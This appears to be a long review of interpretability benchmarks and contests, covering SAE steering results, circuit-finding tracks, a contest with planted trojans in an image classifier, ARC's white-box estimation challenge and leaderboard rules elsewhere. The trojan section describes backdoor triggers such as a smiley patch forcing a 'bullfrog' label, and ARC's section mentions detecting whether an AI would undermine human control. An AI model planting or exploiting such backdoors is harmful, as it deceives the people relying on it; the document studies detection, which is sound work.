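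To find features of the second kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours when converted straight into logits. They then amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and check how likely the best-placed of those tokens becomes. The resulting output score takes one run of the model and no labelled data. Arad and colleagues dropped features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B:

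| Entry | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench's own result | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain came from rerunning the experiment. They suggest that the cause was a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. The score nearly tripled without any change of method, so small gaps between rows from different papers are hard to trust. They didn't rerun ReFT-r1, whose score might also have improved.

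The filter also changes which concepts the SAE is tested on, because each AxBench concept comes with one SAE feature and dropping the feature drops the concept. Suppose a method scores 1.0 on 100 concepts and 0 on the other 400. Its average is 0.2, but a filter that keeps only the 100 would raise it to 1.0. Knowing in advance which features will work is valuable, and the output score seems to provide that. But the other methods in the table are scored on all the concepts, including those dropped for the SAE. A fair table would score every method on the same concepts or add a column for how many each method attempted.

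Jørgensen and Hansen went further and relabelled the features. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that fire mostly on posts with a given tag. They discarded features with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. Their SAEs came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA but remained behind prompting.

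This shows that some SAE features steer well. But the selection process uses thousands of human labels, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they need none. If AxBench had separate categories for methods with and without labels, an SAE with this selection process would belong with the supervised methods.

Work on selecting features has continued. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much steering a feature needs, using only the SAE's weights. The number of other features that point in nearly the same direction predicts this moderately well, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in magnitude, though less well in deep layers. AxBench did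 not prompt all of this work, since researchers already doubted that a feature's activations describe its effects. But Arad and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen both present their work as a response to AxBench's results, which is fairly direct evidence that an open comparison changed what people worked on.

### Probes, raw dimensions and neurons

AxBench changed the task, the data and the scoring when it opened its table to other methods, so it can't isolate the effect of the wider category. RAVEL comes closer to isolating that effect, because both SAEBench and MIB use it. Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that combines DAS with a learned choice of features as an upper reference point for SAEs on RAVEL, and it scored 0.87. In MIB, DAS leads all six RAVEL columns. Including DAS shows how much better a method can do with labels, but it doesn't change which SAE is best.

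Differences in supervision can't explain all of the SAEs' poor results. In MIB, SAE features were generally no better than raw dimensions chosen with the same labelled data, so the SAE added a lot of computation without helping with that task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, when it compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes trained directly on the activations did better than probes limited to a few SAE features, including on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, though Google DeepMind later released a second large collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2. This is one of the clearest cases of researchers changing direction after a comparison with simpler methods. The comparison had no leaderboard, so the team changed direction because of the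 methods it chose to compare, not the prospect of a public rank.

Neurons, the individual units inside a model's MLP blocks, have also become a serious alternative to SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, two of whose authors worked on AxBench, traces circuits through MLP neurons directly and reports that these circuits can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. This is compatible with SAEBench's finding that SAE features are much easier to describe than neurons, because a circuit can consist of a few neurons that are each hard to describe. A researcher may therefore not need an SAE to find a small circuit, but might need one to find a circuit whose parts are easy to describe.

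Commercial use of SAEs offers little evidence either way. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a public interface for controlling Llama-3-8B through SAE features. The company deprecated the interface in February 2026 in a one-line notice that gives no reason.

### Concepts that nobody supplied

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew the concept before they started. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that this is the wrong test. Detection and steering start from a known concept, while the aim of discovery is to find one. For example, an auditor may want to know which unsuspected features of a text bias a model's decisions. A linear probe can't help until the auditor suspects a particular feature and has labelled examples of it. An SAE offers thousands of candidates without either, and the paper surveys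 recent positive results from using SAEs for discovery.

AxBench takes most of its concepts from the labels of SAE features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's first collection of SAEs. SAEs had therefore been used for some of the discovery before the benchmark tested any methods, and every method was then tested with the resulting list. The scores don't count this contribution. SAEs weren't essential to it, though, since people can write such lists themselves, as Wu and colleagues did with 20 rules for their tests under attack.

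The objection applies to SAE-only benchmarks too. Karvonen and colleagues note that their supervised measures cover only concepts with reliable labels, a small fraction of what a model represents. Automated interpretability samples features without choosing the concept first, but it tests whether a description is accurate, and an auditor may learn nothing new from an accurately described feature.

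The argument limits what the negative results can establish, but it doesn't show that SAEs are better at discovery than the alternatives. An auditor could also cluster the texts, or ask a language model to read them and propose explanations. To compare these methods, organisers could build a secret bias into a model and count how many guesses an auditor needs to find it with each method. The concept would not be supplied in advance for any of them.

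## What competition entrants submitted, 2024 to 2026

In a contest that ended in 2024, the organisers planted secret faults in an image model and paid entrants who identified them. Organisers publish a contest's rules before researchers submit entries, so one can check whether the entries follow them.

### Planted trojans, judged by people

A trojan is a fault that someone deliberately trains into a model so that a particular trigger produces a wrong answer. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on an image classifier with 16 trojans. For example, pasting a smiley emoji onto any picture made the model label it "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. The organisers disclosed 12 trojans, four triggered by patches such as the emoji, four by styles such as wood grain spread over the whole picture, and four by natural features such as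 a fork. They kept four more natural-feature trojans secret.

In the main challenge, entrants submitted ten images or captions for each disclosed trojan. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. Guessing would score 12.5%, and the best earlier method had scored 49%. The rules, in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, offered $4,000 to the best entry that beat this record and excluded entries made entirely with other people's code.

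Four entries feature in the contest report:

| Entry | How it works | Secret trojans found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues) | Trains an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer | 4 |
| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | Ranks words by how strongly they influence the model's answer | 4 |
| FEUD (Moore and colleagues) | Reconstructs the trigger, captions it and redraws it more realistically | 3 |
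| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | Adjusts the pixels of an image until it matches what the model looks for | 3 |

RFLA-Gen2 set a new record in the main challenge. It is a modified version of a method the organisers had tested the year before.

A fifth entrant, Nguyen, used an existing tool called SNAFUE to find one secret trojan. The rules allowed any method for finding the secret trojans, whereas the main challenge would have rejected an entry made only with someone else's code. This was the only entry made with an off-the-shelf tool, so it is not enough to establish a pattern.

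The two entries that found all four secret trojans were the only ones that compared the faulty model with a clean one. Nicolson, for example, looked for words that affected the faulty model but not an ordinary image classifier. Using the available clean model was sensible, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault may not have one.

No method in the contest reliably exposed the style trojans, and entrants had little need to expose them to score well. An entry that was perfect on the other eight trojans and only guessed on the four style trojans would score (8 + 4 × 0.125) / 12, or 71%, far above the old record.

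Casper and colleagues also list strengths that the score did not measure. FEUD made the most realistic images, TextCAVs can test any concept a person thinks of, and Prototype Generation may be better at showing unusual features. No entry was best in every respect. The contest probably encouraged this variety by accepting anything that might help a person and putting captions and images in one table.

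### Ten methods from three groups

The 2025 BlackboxNLP contest on MIB prescribed the format much more strictly. Arad and colleagues count three teams with eight methods for finding circuits and one team with two methods for finding variables. Eight of the variable team's nine authors also belonged to one of the circuit teams, so the ten methods came from about three research groups. Another circuit team included Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who helped to organise the contest, and four of its seven members had worked on MIB.

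The circuit teams described their work in three papers titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, each with a different subtitle. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles, which combine several methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that three versions of edge attribution patching give to each edge. Their sequential ensemble uses the scores from a fast method, EAP-IG-inputs, as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to remove. Their hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

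Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they selected edges. A positive score means an edge helps the model give the right answer, and a negative score means it hurts. When they recalculated the scores on ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 had scores that were positive in some samples and negative in others. They dropped edges with an uncertain sign. They also reserved a share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by the size of the score, whatever its sign.

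Their third change concerned how to assemble the circuit. The usual greedy method starts at the output and works backwards, adding the best available edges as it goes. Nikankin and colleagues replaced it with integer linear programming, which looks for the best complete set:

maximise Σ a(e)·x(e), subject to Σ x(e) ≤ k

Here a(e) is an edge's score, x(e) is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if it doesn't, and k is the size limit. Further constraints keep the circuit connected. This method found sets of edges with much higher total scores, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the edge scores themselves don't match the edges' true importance.

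Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored whole paths from the model's input to its output instead of single edges. Their method changes the messages passed along one path and measures the effect on the output. On IOI, it recovered the circuit known from earlier work.

These are the CPR scores in the three columns that every team entered, along with two of MIB's baselines:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Columns filled, of 11 |
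|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 11 |
| Exact edge patching (baseline) | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 3 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 9 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3 |

The hybrid beats EAP-IG-inputs by 31% on GPT-2, but it beats exact edge patching by only 6%. Path scoring does well on GPT-2, but on Qwen-2.5 its score is not far above that of a random ordering, which is about 0.25. Edge selection does especially well on CMD, though its margin is often only 0.01. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner".

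The edge-selection entry closely follows MIB's scoring. Nikankin and colleagues used one method for CPR and another for CMD. Both build on MIB's code, which ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. They also chose the reserved share of positive edges separately for each task-model pair, as the rules allow. On the public test data, each method beat the baseline in four of six columns, by less than 5% in all but one case.

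None of the three teams built circuits from whole nodes, which add a lot to a circuit's size under MIB's formula. This fits the incentive to keep circuits small, but it is weak evidence that the incentive affected their choices. If each team had chosen between nodes and edges at random, all three would have avoided nodes one time in eight.

Two of the teams submitted entries for only the two smallest models, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, which was the minimum number required. Arad and colleagues mention memory limits, running time and scarce GPUs before the deadline as possible reasons for the empty cells. They didn't measure how much compute each method used, so the comparison favors the hybrid, which has to run all four of its component methods.

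### Non-linear featurizers

Both variable entries, from a team led by Lea Hirlimann, modify DAS, the strongest baseline. One entry adds a small neural network during training, which lets the features combine in more complex ways. The other drops the network and keeps only tanh, a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. These are the averages over layers for Llama-3.1, in percent:

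| Variable | DAS | Tanh only | Network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the right option | 77 | – | 81 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains are large for facts about cities, small for multiple choice and absent for arithmetic. The track does not limit complexity, which encourages this kind of entry, and some of the gain may come from flexibility alone. However, the simpler version scored as well as the more complex one on cities, so extra flexibility probably does not explain all of the gain.

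No one entered a multi-layer method in this track, but its single-layer format leaves open whether anyone would have preferred to build one.

### Predicting which models will fail

Philipp Mondorf, who led the ensemble entry, also helps to run a newer contest, which *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes as a companion to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO). The Olympiad tests AI systems on unseen competition problems, and its third edition drew more than 4,000 teams. The new contest is about whether the best of these systems solve problems for sound reasons.

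An entrant's program receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. The program has to predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. One problem, for example, gives the three side lengths of a triangle. The organisers wrote a short program that calculates the answer for other side lengths, so they can generate as many variants as they like. If the model fails on most of the variants, they label its success on the original as spurious.

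The contest has two tracks. Entrants in the main track analyse AIMO's top models of any size, and those in the small-model track analyse the ones with fewer than ten billion parameters. Štefánik and colleagues created the small-model track so that methods that take a lot of compute to train, such as SAEs, would not be at a disadvantage. Methods that need less compute can enter the same track, so the two kinds are still compared.

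Entrants may use weights, activations, token probabilities or any other statistic, including ones that treat the model as a black box. Accuracy is the only score, so an entry could win without explaining anything. In early tests, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it wrote out its reasoning was right 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty is large, about 8 points for the probe and 10 for the classifier, but entrants who start from these baselines have more reason to improve the classifier than the probe.

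Small differences between entries will be hard to interpret. The organisers plan about 240 test cases, from 30 problems and eight models. If the cases were independent, an accuracy of 69% would have a standard error of three percentage points. Cases that share a problem or a model are probably not independent, so the real standard error is likely to be larger.

To make hardware less of an obstacle, the organisers also let teams apply for up to 10,000 hours on H200 graphics processors, and they run the entries on their own machines. The organisers expected 20 to 40 good submissions, but planned to add baselines themselves if fewer than three teams entered. The contest's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists a deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. The proposal also scheduled the final leaderboard for December, so the rules are better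 evidence for now because the final results are not yet available.

### One contest, three network shapes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to the ARC school science questions in MIB) ran a contest in 2026 with the competition platform AIcrowd. ARC eventually wants to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing the system on many inputs might miss that situation, so ARC is looking for methods that work from the model's internals. The contest begins with a much simpler problem, in which entrants receive a network with random weights and estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer when the inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

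The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The alternative, which ARC calls mechanistic, is to calculate the averages from the weights. Each neuron in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input z is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is

E[max(z, 0)] = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)

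where Φ is the standard normal distribution's cumulative probability and φ its density. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives about 0.40.

A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs. The sum is close to normal, especially in a wide network, so the calculation can continue layer by layer. More accurate versions also track higher cumulants, which are numbers that describe how a distribution departs from normal. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, so these methods work best on wide, shallow networks. ARC had already beaten sampling on wide networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), but its methods broke down in deep ones.

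The result is a list of numbers, not an explanation that a person could read, but ARC hopes such methods will later work on trained models. It let entrants use any method, including plain sampling, but strongly expected the best methods to be mechanistic.

AIcrowd ranks entries by their average score over many networks:

score = error × max(0.1, C/B)

The error is the mean squared error on the last layer, C is the computation used and B is the budget. A lower score is better. Halving the number of samples doubles a sampler's error but also halves C, so its score stays about the same until it reaches the floor of 0.1. A sampler can therefore improve only by getting more accuracy from each sample or by using less computation per sample.

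The organisers changed the shape of the network twice:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Plain samples this would buy | 65,000 | 65,000 | 65,500 |

The last row assumes that one run takes 2 × width² × layers operations. The budget was equivalent to almost the same number of samples in every phase, so the phases are easier to compare.

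In the warm-up, the best entries appear to have been variants of ARC's own cumulant method with learned corrections. In Phase 1, where the network had four times as many layers, the best methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then switched to a wider, shallower network, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive.

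The contest's forum listed 26 write-ups for Phase 2 in November 2026 (AIcrowd, 2026). Sixteen of their titles refer to cumulants or moments, in words or symbols, and none names a sampling method. One early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), still combined propagation and sampling in a 3:1 ratio.

This is the clearest case in the four contests of a design choice changing what people submitted. Some participants published write-ups in both phases, so new entrants with different skills can't be the whole explanation. But Phase 2's stricter computing rules and the months of shared learning before it may also have contributed. Participants also chose whether to publish write-ups, and those who did knew that ARC preferred mechanistic methods.

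### Getting around the operation counter

Entrants responded even more directly to the way the contest counted computation. In AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026), the organisers report that the contest had counted arithmetic on 64-bit numbers the same as arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Many entrants packed two 32-bit numbers into each 64-bit one and got two results from an operation that was counted once. The contest didn't count moving data, so some entrants could calculate large tables in advance and look up values without adding to their total.

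Others brought their own compiled code and ran it outside the counter. AIcrowd counted this code's compute by running time, at roughly the rate for one processor core, but entrants had access to 16 virtual processors. AIcrowd checked a random sample of submissions and found that the vast majority had not used this loophole. It made 64-bit arithmetic and data movement count for more, limited entrants' own code to one core, and banned computation outside the counter entirely in Phase 2.

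Some teams also tuned their entries to the public test networks, even using the networks' names. The rules allowed this, but AIcrowd awards the prizes after rerunning each team's chosen entries on new networks, so public scores are not final.

These tricks are stronger evidence that incentives influenced entrants than a method's popularity would be. A team might choose sampling because it is simple or familiar, but packing numbers so that an operation counter undercounts has little use outside the contest.

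### A prize for scores and a prize for ideas

ARC offers prizes for the best scores and for the best algorithmic contribution. The score prizes were $40,000 in Phase 1 and $80,000 in Phase 2, and the contribution prizes were $10,000 and $20,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) requires candidates for the contribution prize to describe their method in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

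ARC's staff judge this prize themselves. In ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), they say they want methods that improve their understanding, and that they are less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. Scores still matter because ARC expects to read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries first. It expects to reward the entry whose new mechanistic ideas most improved performance over known methods.

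*A technique census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry, surveys the published methods with help from a language model. It cites one team that examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than its own, nearly all undocumented. The survey concludes that "score prizes reward silence". In Phase 2, *Everything we tried* describes the same incentive from the position of a team with no hope of reaching the top. 504aldo, a one-person team ranked about tenth, published its code and 25 failed ideas before the phase had closed.

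Entrants benefit from keeping their methods secret only while the contest is running. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners must release their code under an open licence or forfeit the prize. Undocumented entries that don't win can stay private.

Four Phase 1 entries show how much the two kinds of method differed. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaces random inputs with the same evenly spread set for every network. *Phase 1 write-up*, by another team, presents a cumulant method as an algorithmic contribution. In an update to the survey, jamesrahenry (2026) reports that Team Puffi entered one method of each kind.

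| Entry | Approach | Public score, × 10⁻⁷ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, first method | Fixed inputs with a cumulant correction | 0.91 |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed inputs | 1.55 |
| Reference | Plain sampling | 6.47 |
| *Phase 1 write-up* | Cumulants | 9.97 |
| Team Puffi, second method | Cumulants | 16.5 |

Team Puffi's second method scored 18 times worse than its first, so there was no reason to submit it based on score alone. But on 30 networks with 32 layers, its error was 77% lower than that of the cumulant method it started from, which is the kind of progress ARC's guidelines describe. The first method also used a cumulant calculation over the first nine layers to make a correction, which reduced the final error by about 18%.

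The judged prize therefore gave Team Puffi a reason to finish and explain a method that could not win on score. It may have motivated other teams too, but researchers also publish for reputation, and AIcrowd offered smaller awards for helping other participants. Some high scorers published no write-up, so we don't know what they would have written.

### Expertise, supplied code, deadlines and hardware

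In the two smaller contests, researchers' existing expertise explains the entries at least as well as the rules do. Tagade and Rumbelow used a method they had published in 2023 and modified it for the contest because its usual objective tended to hide trojans behind the ordinary features of a class. The rules influenced the details of their method more than their choice of it.

The code that the MIB organisers supplied is a strong alternative explanation for what entrants submitted. It included working versions of edge attribution patching and DAS. The ensemble team combined methods from this code, Nikankin and colleagues built on it, and Hirlimann's team extended DAS. Only path scoring started from a clearly different idea. A team that used the supplied code to save time could have submitted much the same entry under a different scoring formula.

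Deadlines and submission limits also affected how much teams could try. BlackboxNLP gave teams eleven weeks from its call to the results deadline, while the SaTML contest ran for six months. MIB let teams submit two entries a week, while ARC's contest let them submit up to 50 a day in Phase 1 and ten a day in Phase 2, so ARC's entrants could try far more ideas.

Two MIB teams filled only three of the eleven available columns, probably in large part because of hardware. Hardware matters less in ARC's contest, where every entry runs on the organisers' machines with the same budget.

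One contest had four featured entries and another had four overlapping teams, so any of these explanations alone could produce the observed pattern. The counts also exclude people who read the rules and decided not to enter, including researchers whose methods didn't fit the format.

ARC's contest may also be unusual because it encouraged entrants to use language models. *Phase 1 write-up* reports that Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the documents, while a person directed the research. Entrants who work this way depend less on methods they already know, so they may adapt to a rule change more quickly than the MIB teams could in 2025.

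## Category rules in other machine-learning leaderboards

Most interpretability contests have had too few entries to separate the effect of a rule from the effects of expertise, supplied code or hardware. Some other machine-learning leaderboards have attracted hundreds or thousands of entries, and a few have kept the same categories for years, so their entrants' responses to the rules are easier to see.

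### Defences that RobustBench excludes

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a leaderboard that ranks defences against such changes, with separate rankings for different kinds of attack. In one, an attacker may change each colour value in the image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In another, the limit applies to the combined size of all the changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. A third ranking has no attacker and uses images with ordinary damage such as blur.

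The attack rankings are based on robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, so RobustBench estimates it by running AutoAttack, a sequence of four automated attacks, and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly after all four. The true figure can't be higher than this estimate, but it can be lower, because the attacks may miss changes that cause errors.

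Some defences score well only because they prevent attacks from finding harmful changes that still exist. Three of the four attacks use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. If a defence rounds the pixel values before classifying the image, small changes usually vanish in the rounding and the gradient is zero. The gradient then gives no information about which changes would be harmful, even if such changes are easy to find in some other way.

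Croce and colleagues therefore exclude models with zero gradients, models whose output is partly random, and models that run an optimisation procedure on each image before answering. They had repeatedly seen these features in published defences that later failed, including some that their developers had tested with specially designed attacks. They acknowledge that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard, since randomness can sometimes improve robustness, and promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test.

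Later work partly supports the ban on randomness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that defences are often just as robust without randomness, and that randomness can help an attacker who keeps trying. For example, if a random defence fails on 5% of attempts with a given image, it looks 95% reliable against a single attempt, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

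The top entries came to use adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attack has altered. In 2021, two papers that used it with very large networks held the first three places in one of the main rankings, with robust accuracies between 64.6% and 66.6%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reached about 74% by scaling up the same approach.

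The rules probably explain little of adversarial training's success on RobustBench. It was already a widely accepted defence before the leaderboard existed, because models trained this way had withstood many thorough attacks. The rules do explain why other kinds of defence are absent from the table, so a reader can't tell whether any of them would have done well.

RobustBench's way of handling doubtful scores would suit interpretability. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the table shows the model's AutoAttack score beside its lowest accuracy under any attack. A circuit leaderboard could similarly show the largest gap anyone has found between a circuit and the full model after disabling the same heads in both. Organisers couldn't search every entry for the worst set of heads, but competitors would have a reason to search each other's entries for it.

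### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its organiser, the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts entries into two divisions, whose original rules appear in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019). In the closed division, entrants must use a model mathematically identical to the reference version and may make only limited changes to training settings. In the open division, they must keep the same data and quality measure but may change the model and the training procedure. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the closed division is meant to compare hardware and software "apples-to-apples", and the open division to foster innovation.

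Companies mostly use the closed division. *MLPerf Training v6.0*, a page for investors by What The Chip Happened, reports 227 closed results from 24 organisations in the June 2026 training round. In the April 2025 inference round, 23 organisations submitted nearly 18,000 results. AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025) reports that most of the activity was in the closed category for data centres. Neither source gives a total for the open division, so the exact split is unclear.

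Comparing open entries with closed ones shows how much the closed rules limit speed. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) describes a 2020 round for supercomputers and compares each open entry with the fastest closed entry on the same machine. On Japan's Fugaku, the open entry was 3.38 times faster at a cosmology task. On another machine, ABCI, open entries were 2.61 times faster at the same task and 1.12 times faster at a climate task.

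Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) reported a larger gain in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). Training a large Llama model to the target quality on a single rack of Nvidia chips took 475 minutes. HPE cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, an initial period in which the size of the model's updates gradually increases, and to 50 minutes by also using fewer examples per update.

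For comparison, Nvidia's GB300 chips were 5.4 times faster than its older H200 chips on a fine-tuning test in the same round. The tests differ, but two training settings can evidently matter as much as a new generation of hardware. A table without the closed rules could rank companies by how well they tune training settings.

The main drawback of the open division is that winning it means little. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) warns that open results are generally not comparable with closed ones or with each other, so a company that enters can't easily claim to have beaten anyone. Incentive theory predicts that such a category will get few entries. But most entrants sell hardware or cloud computing to customers who want to compare machines, so these companies might have preferred the closed division anyway.

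Entrants also innovate within the closed rules. Of the 227 closed results in June 2026, 64 used four-bit numbers for part of the training, which takes less memory and time than the usual longer formats. The rules fix the model but let entrants choose the number format, which gives companies a reason to work on formats. Chip makers were already building hardware for four-bit arithmetic, though, so MLPerf was at most one reason for this work.

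Readers can tell little from the label "open" about how an entry differs from a closed one. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* describes an open entry by the cloud company Lambda that used a new way of routing work inside a model and cut the longest waits for a first token by 31%. AMD entered a language-model result in the open division in 2025 but says it followed the closed division's constraints. Its chip had launched six weeks before the deadline. In 2026 AMD entered a video-generation result in the open division, which limits comparison with competitors, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

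A separate category for multi-layer interpretability methods could have the same problem. *MLPerf HPC* could measure how much the open entries gained only because the same machines had also run the closed version. This is another reason to test a multi-layer method on a single layer too.

### Limiting text but not computing power

The BabyLM Challenge tests how well a language model can learn from roughly as much language as a child encounters. One of its organisers, Aaron Mueller, later led the work on MIB. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced three tracks. Two supplied fixed sets of texts, of 10 million and 100 million words, so that entrants would concentrate on model design and training. The third limited only the amount of text, so entrants could choose their own sources and add data such as images.

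*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first round's more than 30 submissions. The winners used LTG-BERT, an improved version of an older design that learns by filling in missing words. Many other teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easier material before harder material, but mostly gained little from it. The organisers had named curriculum learning in their call as one of the approaches they hoped to see. That may have encouraged teams to try it, but it is also an obvious idea in a contest inspired by how children learn.

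The 2024 BabyLM Challenge had 31 submissions and a new track for models that learn from both images and text. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), a hybrid model that learned both to fill in missing words and to predict the next one did best on text. The new track attracted entries, but none beat the organisers' baselines in its first year.

The organisers also found that average performance was strongly related to the amount of computation used in training. The rules capped the number of words in the training text but not the number of passes over it, so a team with more hardware could train on the same 100 million words many times. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes.

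The missing rule probably explains a good part of the ranking here, though teams with access to more computation may also have had more experience. MIB's circuit track has a similar gap, because it caps the number of edges in a circuit but not the computation used to find them. A leaderboard that limits one resource will tend to favour entrants with plenty of the resources it doesn't limit.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

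LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, let developers test unreleased models on its voters without publishing the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies benefited most from this. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%.

Private testing can raise a score by luck. If 27 equally good variants have scores with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after release will gradually remove that advantage, provided the organisers don't count the votes that the developer used to choose the variant.

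A developer can also learn what the site's voters like, and new votes from the same kinds of voters won't remove that advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that training on Arena data improved performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts. The paper describes this as overfitting to the Arena rather than an improvement in general quality.

LM Arena replied that in March 2024 it had published its policy on testing unreleased models, and that any developer could use it. In its view, a company that chooses to run fewer tests has not been treated unfairly. It rejected the proposal to publish scores for unreleased models because nobody else could check them, but it agreed to revise how it chooses which models to show to voters.

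LM Arena had already tightened another rule in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preferences. That version reached second place, while the version Meta released came 32nd. LM Arena said that Meta should have disclosed the customisation more clearly.

The permission for private testing explains how Meta could compare so many variants on real voters, but not why it wanted to, since companies also compare variants to please their customers. Interpretability researchers can do something similar without an organiser's permission, because MIB's public test data let them try as many versions of a method as they like before they submit one. Organisers could ask entrants to state how many versions they tried, so that readers could allow for luck.

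### Parameter Golf's two tracks

In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, entrants trained small language models to predict web text. The rules limited the trained model and its code to a combined 16 megabytes, and training to ten minutes on eight H100 chips. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

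The contest had a record track and a non-record track. According to documentation on Mintlify from the start of the contest, the non-record track was for experimental ideas and models that needed more than ten minutes of training. To set a record, an entrant had to beat the current best by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of prediction error, and do enough repeated runs to show that the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance. This margin works somewhat like the one in Blum and Hardt's Ladder.

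OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports over 2,000 submissions from more than 1,000 participants. In the non-record track, OpenAI focused less on scores than on whether an idea was technically interesting. Its 15 favourites included models that don't write text strictly from left to right. Half of the entries on the non-record leaderboard beat the supplied baseline's score of 1.22, and the best reached 1.12.

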